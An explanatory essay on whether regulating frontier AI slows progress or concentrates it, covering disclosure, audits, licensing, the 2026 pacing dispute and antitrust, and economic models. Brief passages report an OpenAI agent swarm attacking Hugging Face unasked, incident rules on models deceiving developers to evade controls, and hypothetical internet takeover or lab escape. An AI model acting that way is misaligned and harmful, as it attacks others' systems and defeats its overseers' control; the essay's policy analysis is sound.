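# Does regulating AI development slow progress or concentrate it? The arguments and the evidence from past regulated technologies

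## What regulating AI development means and how its effects can be measured

Regulation of AI development covers rules on how companies build, test and release artificial intelligence, as distinct from rules on how a hospital, an employer or a police force may use it. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. Compared with having no such rules, regulating these companies could slow progress, direct the same amount of progress towards different products, or leave the same advances coming from fewer organisations. Critics expect slower progress or fewer organisations, while defenders hope for different products and some of them would welcome a halt.

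Whether a rule covers development or use affects what it can reach. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that governments can and already do regulate use within their borders, but that no single government can limit which capabilities exist, because frontier development takes place in many countries and draws on published knowledge and computing power that anyone can rent. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that rules on use also affect development, because they raise costs for a developer's customers, and if those customers hold back from adopting AI, developers have less reason to build it. They would regulate large companies, identified by a measure such as annual spending on AI research, rather than particular models or uses.

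### The instruments, from light to heavy

Disclosure is the lightest form of regulation. A developer publishes a safety framework, a document saying which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and then carries on building. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank, endorses mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Incident reporting adds a duty to tell an authority when something goes wrong, and what developers must report depends on how an incident is defined. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), in its summary of a July 2026 bill, listed unauthorised access to a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer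 to get round controls.

In an audit, an outsider checks the developer's work. The audit's value depends partly on who pays for it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, notes that before the financial crisis banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many shaky mortgage securities got top ratings. Under liability, a developer doesn't need permission to release a model but pays if the model does harm, which should make the developer careful before release. Lorica warns that courts would have to separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it, and insurers would have to price harms that have little history.

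Pre-deployment approval means that an authority must clear a product before its release. Developers must complete paperwork and wait for a decision, whether their product is safe or dangerous. Limits on chips or training runs apply earlier, by restricting the computing power a developer may buy or use.

Conditions on public funding are harder to place on this scale because they forbid nothing. A government only declines to pay for certain work, though this can come close to a ban in a field that depends on grants. But Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of a frontier model at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and private money pays for it, so funding conditions would probably constrain universities and hardly affect the leading companies.

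The strictest forms of regulation are moratoria, which halt an activity for a time, and bans. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, as Stanciuc reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). Other proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. Lorica asks whether that includes a coding agent that tidies up a training pipeline, and doubts that a ban without a clear definition would prohibit anything specific.

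Findings about one regulatory instrument are a poor guide to the effects of another. Publishing a framework takes staff time that a company with billions in funding will barely notice and delays no releases, whereas an approval requirement can delay every release. A moratorium is meant to slow the field, so its proponents would count a slowdown as success. Critics who cite drug approval delays to oppose a disclosure law are comparing different instruments, as are defenders who cite a disclosure law's mild effects to support licensing.

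### Laws in force and proposals in Congress

As of December 2026, American state laws regulate AI development lightly, while the bills in Congress range up to much stricter rules. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027. Illinois SB 315 goes further and will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates uses according to their risk, but also places duties on the makers of general-purpose models.

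In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

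*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to verify what developers do.
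- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

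A rule's wording can understate how much the government constrains developers in practice. The June order is voluntary, but Ramzanali and Lenhart write that in the same month Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The administration lifted both restrictions within weeks. OpenAI had said that, at the government's request, it was starting with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners", and on 8 July it was reported that the administration had cleared the model, GPT-5.6, for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that government approval had become the practice. Hashim and colleagues take the similar view that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration already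 does.

Official wording can also overstate what developers must do. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Anyone measuring the effect of American rules in 2026 has to record what developers actually faced, and a dataset that recorded "voluntary testing" for June of that year would be wrong.

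### Pace, direction and concentration

Pace is how quickly new capabilities and useful products arrive, and direction is what kind they are. A rule might not affect the pace but still turn developers away from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, or from general systems towards narrow medical ones. The usual measures of pace tend not to capture this change, because ten chatbots and ten drug-design tools both count as ten releases.

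Concentration means that fewer organisations hold a growing share of something. Market concentration concerns sales and users. Research concentration concerns who runs the experiments, employs the scientists and owns the computing power. Concentration of decision-making power concerns who decides what gets built, when it is released and who may use it. Each can change without the others. The MONITOR Act would give one federal office a veto over releases that several companies now decide for themselves. This could happen without changing any company's sales. Universities could also lose their last frontier researchers to industry while the number of companies competing for customers grows.

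Measuring a rule's effect on market concentration also requires a baseline. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten in 2025, before SB 53 took effect. A concentrated market after a rule takes effect is therefore evidence against the rule only if the rule made the market more concentrated.

A single rule can both slow a field and concentrate it. In a hypothetical market, two large developers each release four models a year and eight small ones each release one. A new approval rule then adds $30 million and six months to every release. The large developers cut back to three models a year each, six of the small ones stop releasing models, and the other two still release one each. Measured by the number of releases, the pace of development halves, from 16 models a year to eight, while the two large developers' combined share rises from 50 to 75 per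 cent. Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Here it doubles, from about 1,560 to 3,125.

The rule hurts the large developers in this example, since they release fewer models than before, but they gain share because their rivals lose more. So a big company's opposition to a rule is poor evidence that the rule will not entrench it. Its support does not by itself prove regulatory capture, in which a rule comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

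### What would have happened anyway

Measuring any of these effects means comparing what happened with what would have happened in the same field over the same years without the rule, which nobody can observe. A simple before-and-after comparison can easily mislead, as a California bill shows. SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that owed much of its ability to time spent "thinking" before each answer, and less to a bigger training run. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan write, virtually all the other frontier companies had followed. This shift happened without the law. Had the governor signed the bill, an observer could have wrongly concluded that it caused the shift by burdening large training runs.

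Researchers try to get round the problem by finding a similar group that the rule did not affect. They then measure how much each group changed and subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that Northland passes an audit rule for AI developers, Southland does not, and researchers want to measure the rule's effect on the number of models released in a year.

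| | Year before the rule | Year after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northland (rule) | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Southland (no rule) | 30 | 42 | +12 |

The estimated effect is (44 − 40) − (42 − 30) = 4 − 12 = −8 models a year. If Northland would otherwise have gained 12, as Southland did, it would have reached 52 instead of 44. This shortfall is easy to miss because Northland's output rose and it still releases more models than Southland.

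The estimate assumes that, without the rule, Northland would have added 12 models, as Southland did. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can check it directly, though researchers can look at whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The estimate also depends on whether growth is compared in numbers or percentages. Southland grew by 40 per cent. If Northland had grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 56 models, which makes the loss 12 models instead of eight. In a field that grows as fast as AI, this choice can matter as much as the data.

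### When the comparison group misleads

The comparison also fails if the rule affects Southland. Suppose that four of Southland's 42 releases came from developers who had moved there to escape Northland's rule, a form of regulatory arbitrage. Without the rule, Southland would have gained only eight models and reached 38, and Northland, with the same gain, would have reached 48. Their combined total would have been 86, the same as it was with the rule. The method would therefore give an estimate of eight lost models, when the rule had only moved four from Northland to Southland.

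The comparison can also understate the rule's effect. Southland's developers may sell in Northland and follow its rule everywhere, because making two versions of a product costs more than making one (the Brussels effect). The rule then slows progress in both countries, so the gap between them shrinks and the rule looks harmless. Advance notice can distort the measurement too. Hashim and colleagues report that most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start only after 18 months. Developers could use that time to rush models out, which would inflate the "before" figure and exaggerate any later fall.

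The method is currently hard to apply to frontier AI. There are so few developers that one company's bad year can hide the effect of a law. Small companies below the legal thresholds are exempt from most of the duties, but they make a poor comparison group because they differ from the leaders in money, staff and computing power, which drive progress. Chinese developers are also a poor comparison group, because they are subject to their own government's rules and to American limits on chips. The American measures of 2026 came in quick succession: SB 53 in January, the executive order and the export controls in June, and the auditing accord in September. Any of them, or none, could have caused a slowdown that autumn. Older technologies sometimes allow a cleaner comparison, because a rule restricted one line of research but not a similar one. In 2001, for example, the US government restricted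 its funding for research on embryonic stem cells but continued to fund research on adult stem cells.

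## The case that frontier AI rules entrench the leading companies

People who agree on little else predict that rules on frontier AI will concentrate the industry by protecting the companies that already lead. Some build or champion open-weight models, some want as little regulation as possible, and others want much more, as long as the industry doesn't write it. Many suspect that the leading companies ask for rules knowing that the rules will protect them.

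### The open-source critics and the 2023 licensing debate

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a government agency should license the most capable AI models. In July a group of researchers, many with ties to OpenAI and Google, published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for such models and discussed licensing as a way to enforce them.

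Jeremy Howard answered it within days in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches machine learning and publishes free software for it. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as an AI model, a computer or a pen, impossible to misuse, so a regulator who insists on safe models has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The developer's own staff keep full access, and can adjust the model, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster than anyone outside. Howard thought a board with the power to license newcomers might become the most powerful body in the world, and an obvious target for capture. He preferred to regulate high-risk uses and make the people who deploy AI liable for harm. In 2024 he made much the same case against California's SB 1047.

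Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing would concentrate the industry and was unenforceable because training costs keep falling. They added that if most products ran on a few companies' models, a single flaw could affect all of them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they still opposed policies that try to keep powerful models in few hands, and favoured defences that work whoever has the model.

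In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said that large companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name of lobbying that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Meta was then the best-known publisher of open-weight models and had much to lose from a rule against them. Both men held to their positions in 2025, when Ng supported a proposed federal freeze on state AI laws and LeCun told a senator alarmed by an Anthropic report on AI-run hacking that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him.

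### Free-market and anti-monopoly critics

Free-market critics object to requiring developers to get permission at all. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a limited-government think tank, has argued for more than a decade that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show serious harm. In 2023 he opposed an AI licensing agency, partly because approval requirements protect companies that already have approval, and by 2025 he was urging Congress to freeze new state AI laws. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups.

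Anti-monopoly critics also worry about entrenchment, but they want stronger enforcement of the law. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025, warned in 2023 that AI could entrench the dominant technology companies and said that existing law already covered much of what they did. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Khan was arguing that the FTC could enforce the law far more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the AI industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well.

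The two camps disagree about whether regulatory capture can be avoided. Thierer and Sacks doubt it, so they want fewer rules for companies to influence. Khan and Karpf blame capture on weak enforcement and on the companies' role in drafting the rules, both of which can change.

### Why a company might ask for rules

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can keep out new competitors, restrict substitutes and keep prices high, all of which are worth money to established firms. Each of these firms stands to gain a lot from a favourable rule, so it pays for lobbyists, campaign contributions and technical advice. Millions of customers bear the cost, but each loses too little to fight back. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set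 for trucks in the 1930s. He found looser limits where farmers relied more on trucks and where trucks posed less of a threat to railways.

American aviation partly fits the theory of regulatory capture. Between 1938 and 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board let no new company join the major airlines. Congress then abolished the controls, even though most of the airlines wanted to keep them.

Stigler's account leaves open why a company would favor rules that raise its own costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from something that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs by enough. In a simple market with two firms, the first firm's profit is (a − 2c₁ + c₂)²/9b, where a and b describe demand and c₁ and c₂ are what each firm spends to supply one unit. If a rule adds x to c₁ and y to c₂, the first firm gains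 only when y is more than 2x. So a company can complain sincerely about the cost of a rule and still gain from it. But the condition is demanding, since a leader that spends three cents a unit on compliance while its rival spends five earns less profit than before, even though the rule hurts the rival more.

### Fixed compliance costs and the number of developers

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A developer writes one safety framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A standard model shows how fixed costs limit the number of firms in a market. Suppose that n identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to supply given what the others supply, which economists call Cournot competition. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity. Each unit costs c to supply, and each firm pays a fixed cost F to be in the market at all. Before paying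 F, each firm earns (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²). New firms enter as long as this exceeds F, so entry stops when

n + 1 = (a − c)/√(bF)

Suppose a new rule adds $10 million to F, the cost of training a model. The figures below are illustrative and assume enough demand to support seven developers when training costs $1 billion.

| Training cost | Fixed cost under the rule | Change in n + 1 | Firms before | Firms after |
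|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.01 billion | −0.5% | 7 | 6.96 |
| $10 million | $20 million | −29% | 79 | 55.6 |

The rule barely changes the number of frontier developers. A market can't have 0.96 of a firm, so a seventh developer that was only just breaking even would leave, but one making any profit would stay. Where training costs little, the same rule removes about a quarter of the firms or more. This supports the open-source critics, who worry about small developers, but it is evidence against blaming a few million dollars of paperwork for the shortage of competitors to OpenAI.

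Defenders of regulation have two replies, and the model can be used to assess both. The first is that training costs concentrate the industry anyway. In the table, raising the training cost from $10 million to $1 billion cuts the number of firms from 79 to seven, even without regulation. Howard accepts much of this, and lists Google's data, its own chips and its data centres among the forces that already favour large companies. But a company can avoid spending $1 billion on its own model by downloading an open-weight one and adapting it for $10 million. If a rule stopped developers from publishing weights, that company would have to pay the full cost, and the market would shrink from 79 firms towards seven. The reply is therefore good against complaints about paperwork but poor against complaints about restrictions on open weights.

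The other reply is that lawmakers can exempt small developers, as the American state laws largely do. An exemption spares those developers the extra $10 million and so removes the 29 per cent fall. But a start-up that grows past the threshold still takes on the full set of duties just as it begins to threaten the leaders, and it may prefer to stay below the threshold or sell itself to one of them.

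Delay could do far more damage than a $10 million bill. Suppose a model that cost $1 billion to train would earn money for a year before a foreign model made it obsolete, but approval takes up six months of that year. The developer then earns half as much from the same investment. In the formula, this is equivalent to doubling F, so n + 1 falls by 29 per cent even at the frontier, and a market that held seven developers has room for four. The entrenchment argument is therefore much stronger against slow pre-deployment approval than against disclosure requirements.

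The model assigns every firm the same cost. This omits a difference that matters to the critics, since an incumbent may already have a compliance department.

### Rules that copy the leaders, and inspectors who depend on them

A rule costs a company least if it requires what the company already does. Karpf accuses Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, of consistently calling for this kind of regulation. Karpf's example is the proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's and check its safety practices. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators and called on governments to require other frontier companies to do the same.

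This is weaker evidence of a scheme than Karpf suggests. Regulators usually start from practices that already work somewhere, and Amodei openly hopes competitors will copy Anthropic. OpenAI promised to match the commitment almost immediately, so it can't be much of an advantage among the leaders. The risk is to companies that work differently. A developer that serves its model from its own computers can monitor customers and cut them off. If a law made that standard practice compulsory, the developer of an open-weight model could not comply, because it can't control downloaded copies.

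Regulators also need people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies. Karpf asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much as employees would eventually apply for jobs at the company, while matching employees' pay would depend on funders with a stake in it. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says Anthropic could revoke any authority over it held by METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei names as an example.

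Karpf's answer is government enforcement. He points out that supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there and backs them with large fines. Legal authority would deal with Gyges's complaint, since the company could no longer send the evaluators away, but it would not solve the problem of pay. A civil servant who inspects Anthropic would face the same temptation to join it, while probably earning a lower salary, so a government inspectorate would need limits on inspectors moving to the industry as well as the power to fine.

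### Capability that stays inside the company

Howard's argument about access applies to any rule that restricts release but not development. If an authority blocks a model's release, the developer still has the model and can use it to do research, write code or build a successor. Market shares may not change, but decision-making power becomes more concentrated, and so does research, because outsiders can't study the best models. Staged release has a similar effect on a smaller scale. When OpenAI began its June 2026 release with a small group of trusted partners, those partners had a better model than their competitors for a time.

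Howard weakens this argument by also claiming that controls on development cannot work. He wrote that people could pool gaming computers over the internet to train large models, and that anyone with about $100 million could train their own. If so, a licensing rule would fail to keep capability inside a few companies. He could answer that law-abiding developers would obey the rule while rich or unscrupulous ones evaded it, but that is a different bad result from control by today's leaders. The $100 million figure is also out of date, since a frontier model now costs at least several times that.

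A rule can also cover a company's internal work. Amodei's evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Outsiders would learn something about unreleased models but still couldn't use them.

### The September 2026 dispute over pacing

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier AI somewhat as governments regulate aviation. Three months later, on 12 September 2026, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought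 an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that none of this meant halting training, and that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

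The second step was legally risky because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei asked the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also agreed. Altman disagreed with Amodei on one point, saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting. Constantin notes that the European Union could not have granted a waiver because it abolished individual exemptions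 in 2004.

In Washington, people who seldom agree opposed the request for an antitrust waiver. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together. The administration called the bid "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article described the exemption sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had written of a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026), writing from the anti-monopoly side in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". President Trump instead asked why the companies wanted regulation that would drive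 them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His objection conflicts with that of his officials, because a rule can't easily both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them from competitors.

A slowdown tends to entrench the leading companies if every company that reaches the frontier must observe the same limit, because challengers can't overtake them by moving faster. If only the leaders slow down, other companies get time to catch up, and the market becomes less concentrated. Amodei's proposal is closer to a common limit, because it covers frontier companies in all democratic countries. There is also an older risk that competitors who meet to discuss safety will end up discussing prices or customers.

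On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California. They want to represent subscribers across the country. Their complaint alleges that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs say the coordination began with a July statement signed by senior employees of several labs. This was apparently the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, in which over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies requested US support for an international effort (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among rivals, but they accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may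 ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

The law behind the complaint is well settled. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explained the difficulty in June, before the dispute began. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification. A formal pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output. Even a court that did weigh the benefits might not count safety among them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

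Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work are also evidence against the companies that join it. A company will stop only if it can verify that the others have stopped and penalise them if they cheat, but written terms on verification and penalties help a plaintiff prove an agreement. A company that decides alone to pause runs little legal risk but may fall behind. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who would order each pause, would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test could still hold back another's product. Companies that lose in court pay three times the damage, which is reason enough for cautious lawyers to advise against any such pause.

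The plaintiffs have difficulty showing that the four companies agreed to pace AI development. Altman promised evaluators, who do not by themselves limit output, and the replies from him and Musk that Constantin quotes contain no rate, date or product. Two months later, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows" what pacing means in practice, which weakens the claim that the companies had already agreed to do it.

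The White House did not take up the call for a slowdown. On 29 September it hosted the industry's leaders, and six companies signed the voluntary auditing accord, which also covers internal controls and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed slowdown needed special protection.

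Felstead's preferred solution is a statute that obliges developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. This would answer the plaintiffs' objection, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but not Stigler's concern that regulation serves the companies it regulates. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that companies may lobby together for a law even if they want it to hurt their competitors, so antitrust law offers little protection against a self-serving statute. In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development, and announced that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. Karpf's camp sees this as a company drafting its own regulation. A legislature could test that suspicion by changing the draft in ways that go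 against Anthropic's interests, such as adding government-appointed evaluators or protection for open-weight developers, and seeing whether the company still supported it.

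## The case that rules can steer or halt AI development

Many supporters of regulation care more about what AI companies build than how fast they build it. Others want governments to ban superintelligence but let other AI research continue. Both groups see the direction of AI as a choice, and object that a handful of companies currently make it.

### How rules change what is worth building

Suppose a developer has $1 billion to spend. It could build a general-purpose agent that would bring in $1.6 billion but has a 5 per cent chance of doing $10 billion of harm to other people. Safeguards costing another $150 million would cut that chance to 0.1 per cent. It could instead build a medical model that would bring in $1.4 billion and harm nobody. The table shows the developer's expected profit in millions of dollars.

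| | No liability | Liability for all harm | Liability, but the developer can pay only $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without safeguards | 600 | 100 | 500 |
| Agent with safeguards | 450 | 440 | 448 |
| Medical model | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Without liability, the developer builds the agent and skips the safeguards. If it has to pay for all the harm, it builds the agent with safeguards. If the safeguards cost $250 million instead, it would switch to the medical model.

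The last column shows why many supporters don't want to rely on liability. A company can't pay out more than it has, so it can ignore most of the cost of a catastrophe, and in this column it skips the safeguards again. A rule that forbids release without the safeguards works no matter how little money the company has, but the regulator must know which safeguards are worth requiring.

### Differential technology development

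The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that societies try to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues built on this idea in *Differential technology development* (2022), advising governments and research funders to delay or halt technologies that increase a risk and bring forward those that reduce it. In the 2024 journal version, they renamed both the paper and the idea *Risk-sensitive innovation*. Their model is climate policy, where governments supported low-emission technologies before fossil fuels had done most of their damage.

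Sandberg, one of the co-authors, develops the argument in his own chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. He looks for technologies that make a dangerous one safer, protect people from it or replace it. Cryptographers, for example, are preparing encryption that quantum computers can't break, although no one yet has a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's encryption. Solar power is a replacement, and early support for it can build on itself because the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings therefore cut the price by almost 90 per cent.

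Sandberg would rather speed up safe technologies than ban dangerous ones, because a ban fails if one capable group ignores it, while a safety technology needs only one willing funder. He also finds that bans affect research funding and commercial development more than they affect the underlying technologies, because researchers and businesses mostly work in the open and obey the law. This supports the case for rules on frontier AI, since the companies that build it are large, visible and dependent on investors.

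It is hard to know in advance which work is safe. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers then used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks such predictions are hardest for general-purpose technologies. AI safety research has already had this problem. Training models on human feedback began partly as a way to make them follow people's intentions, but it then helped turn them into commercial products such as ChatGPT, so anyone who funded it as safety research also sped up the industry.

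In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) apply a similar argument to jobs. They imagine several tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained person through each repair, so the airline no longer needs skilled mechanics. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults and learn new skills. Both could raise productivity, but only the second makes the mechanics' expertise more valuable. They expect companies to build too few tools of the second kind, because leading firms see more profit in automation and the field's highest goal is to build machines that exceed all human abilities.

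AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) draws on the economist Joshua Gans to object that a technology's effect on jobs depends on millions of business decisions that Washington can't plan. That is a good argument against officials choosing products, but a less convincing one against changing taxes, which already influence what businesses buy. A rule on how companies train models, however, would not favour either maintenance tool, because the same frontier model could power both. Acemoglu and colleagues mostly propose measures such as investment in health care and education, tax reform, antitrust enforcement and intellectual property protection for workers' expertise. These would steer the products built on frontier models more than the models themselves.

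### The Acemoglu and Lensman model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines when a society should adopt a technology that could greatly raise output but might turn out to be dangerous. In the model, each sector of the economy uses an old technology or switches to a new one whose productivity grows faster. With probability μ, the new technology will lead to a disaster, meaning it proves to have many harmful uses. If so, the disaster arrives at random, at a rate of λ a year, so each year without one makes it less likely that there will ever be one.

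When disaster strikes, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to how capable it has become. Some can return to the old technology, but each has a probability η of being stuck. A planner who wants the highest total of output minus damage over time should let a sector switch only when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_O and Q_N are the productivity of the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. The discount rate, ρ, sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. α is how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ is the size of the damage. The left side is what the sector would gain this year by switching. The right side is the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck, multiplied by everything it would then lose in later years.

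This is why irreversible harm makes slower adoption optimal. If every sector could always switch back, η and the right side would both be zero, and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive. If a sector might be stuck, it loses a year of extra output by waiting but could lose far more by switching too early. Waiting also reveals whether the danger is real. The planner should therefore start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

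The model's most surprising result is that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption, if the damage it might do exceeds what it produces. Faster growth makes a disaster worse, and it also makes the distant future so productive that a few years' delay matters little. In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial chance of disaster at 20 per cent, the average wait for it at 20 years if it is coming, and the damage at one to five times a sector's output. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Putting these values into the formula gives the share of sectors that should have adopted the new technology if no disaster has yet happened:

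| Year | Remaining chance of disaster | Share, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Share, if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Private firms would adopt the technology sooner because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the expected harm to everyone else would correct this, but the rate would have to differ between sectors because a single rate can't correct the order in which they adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is disinformation on social media, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They suggest barring the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free to use it.

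Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports limits on use better than limits on development. In it, the government can decide only where people use the technology, which improves at the same rate regardless. The model also leaves out foreign competition. It assumes that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone adopts the technology, though Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to make it safe. If so, the case for waiting is weaker and small trials become more valuable. But damage in the model falls only on sectors that have adopted the technology. An AI system that escaped from a laboratory and attacked computer networks would hurt everyone, so slow adoption would offer little protection.

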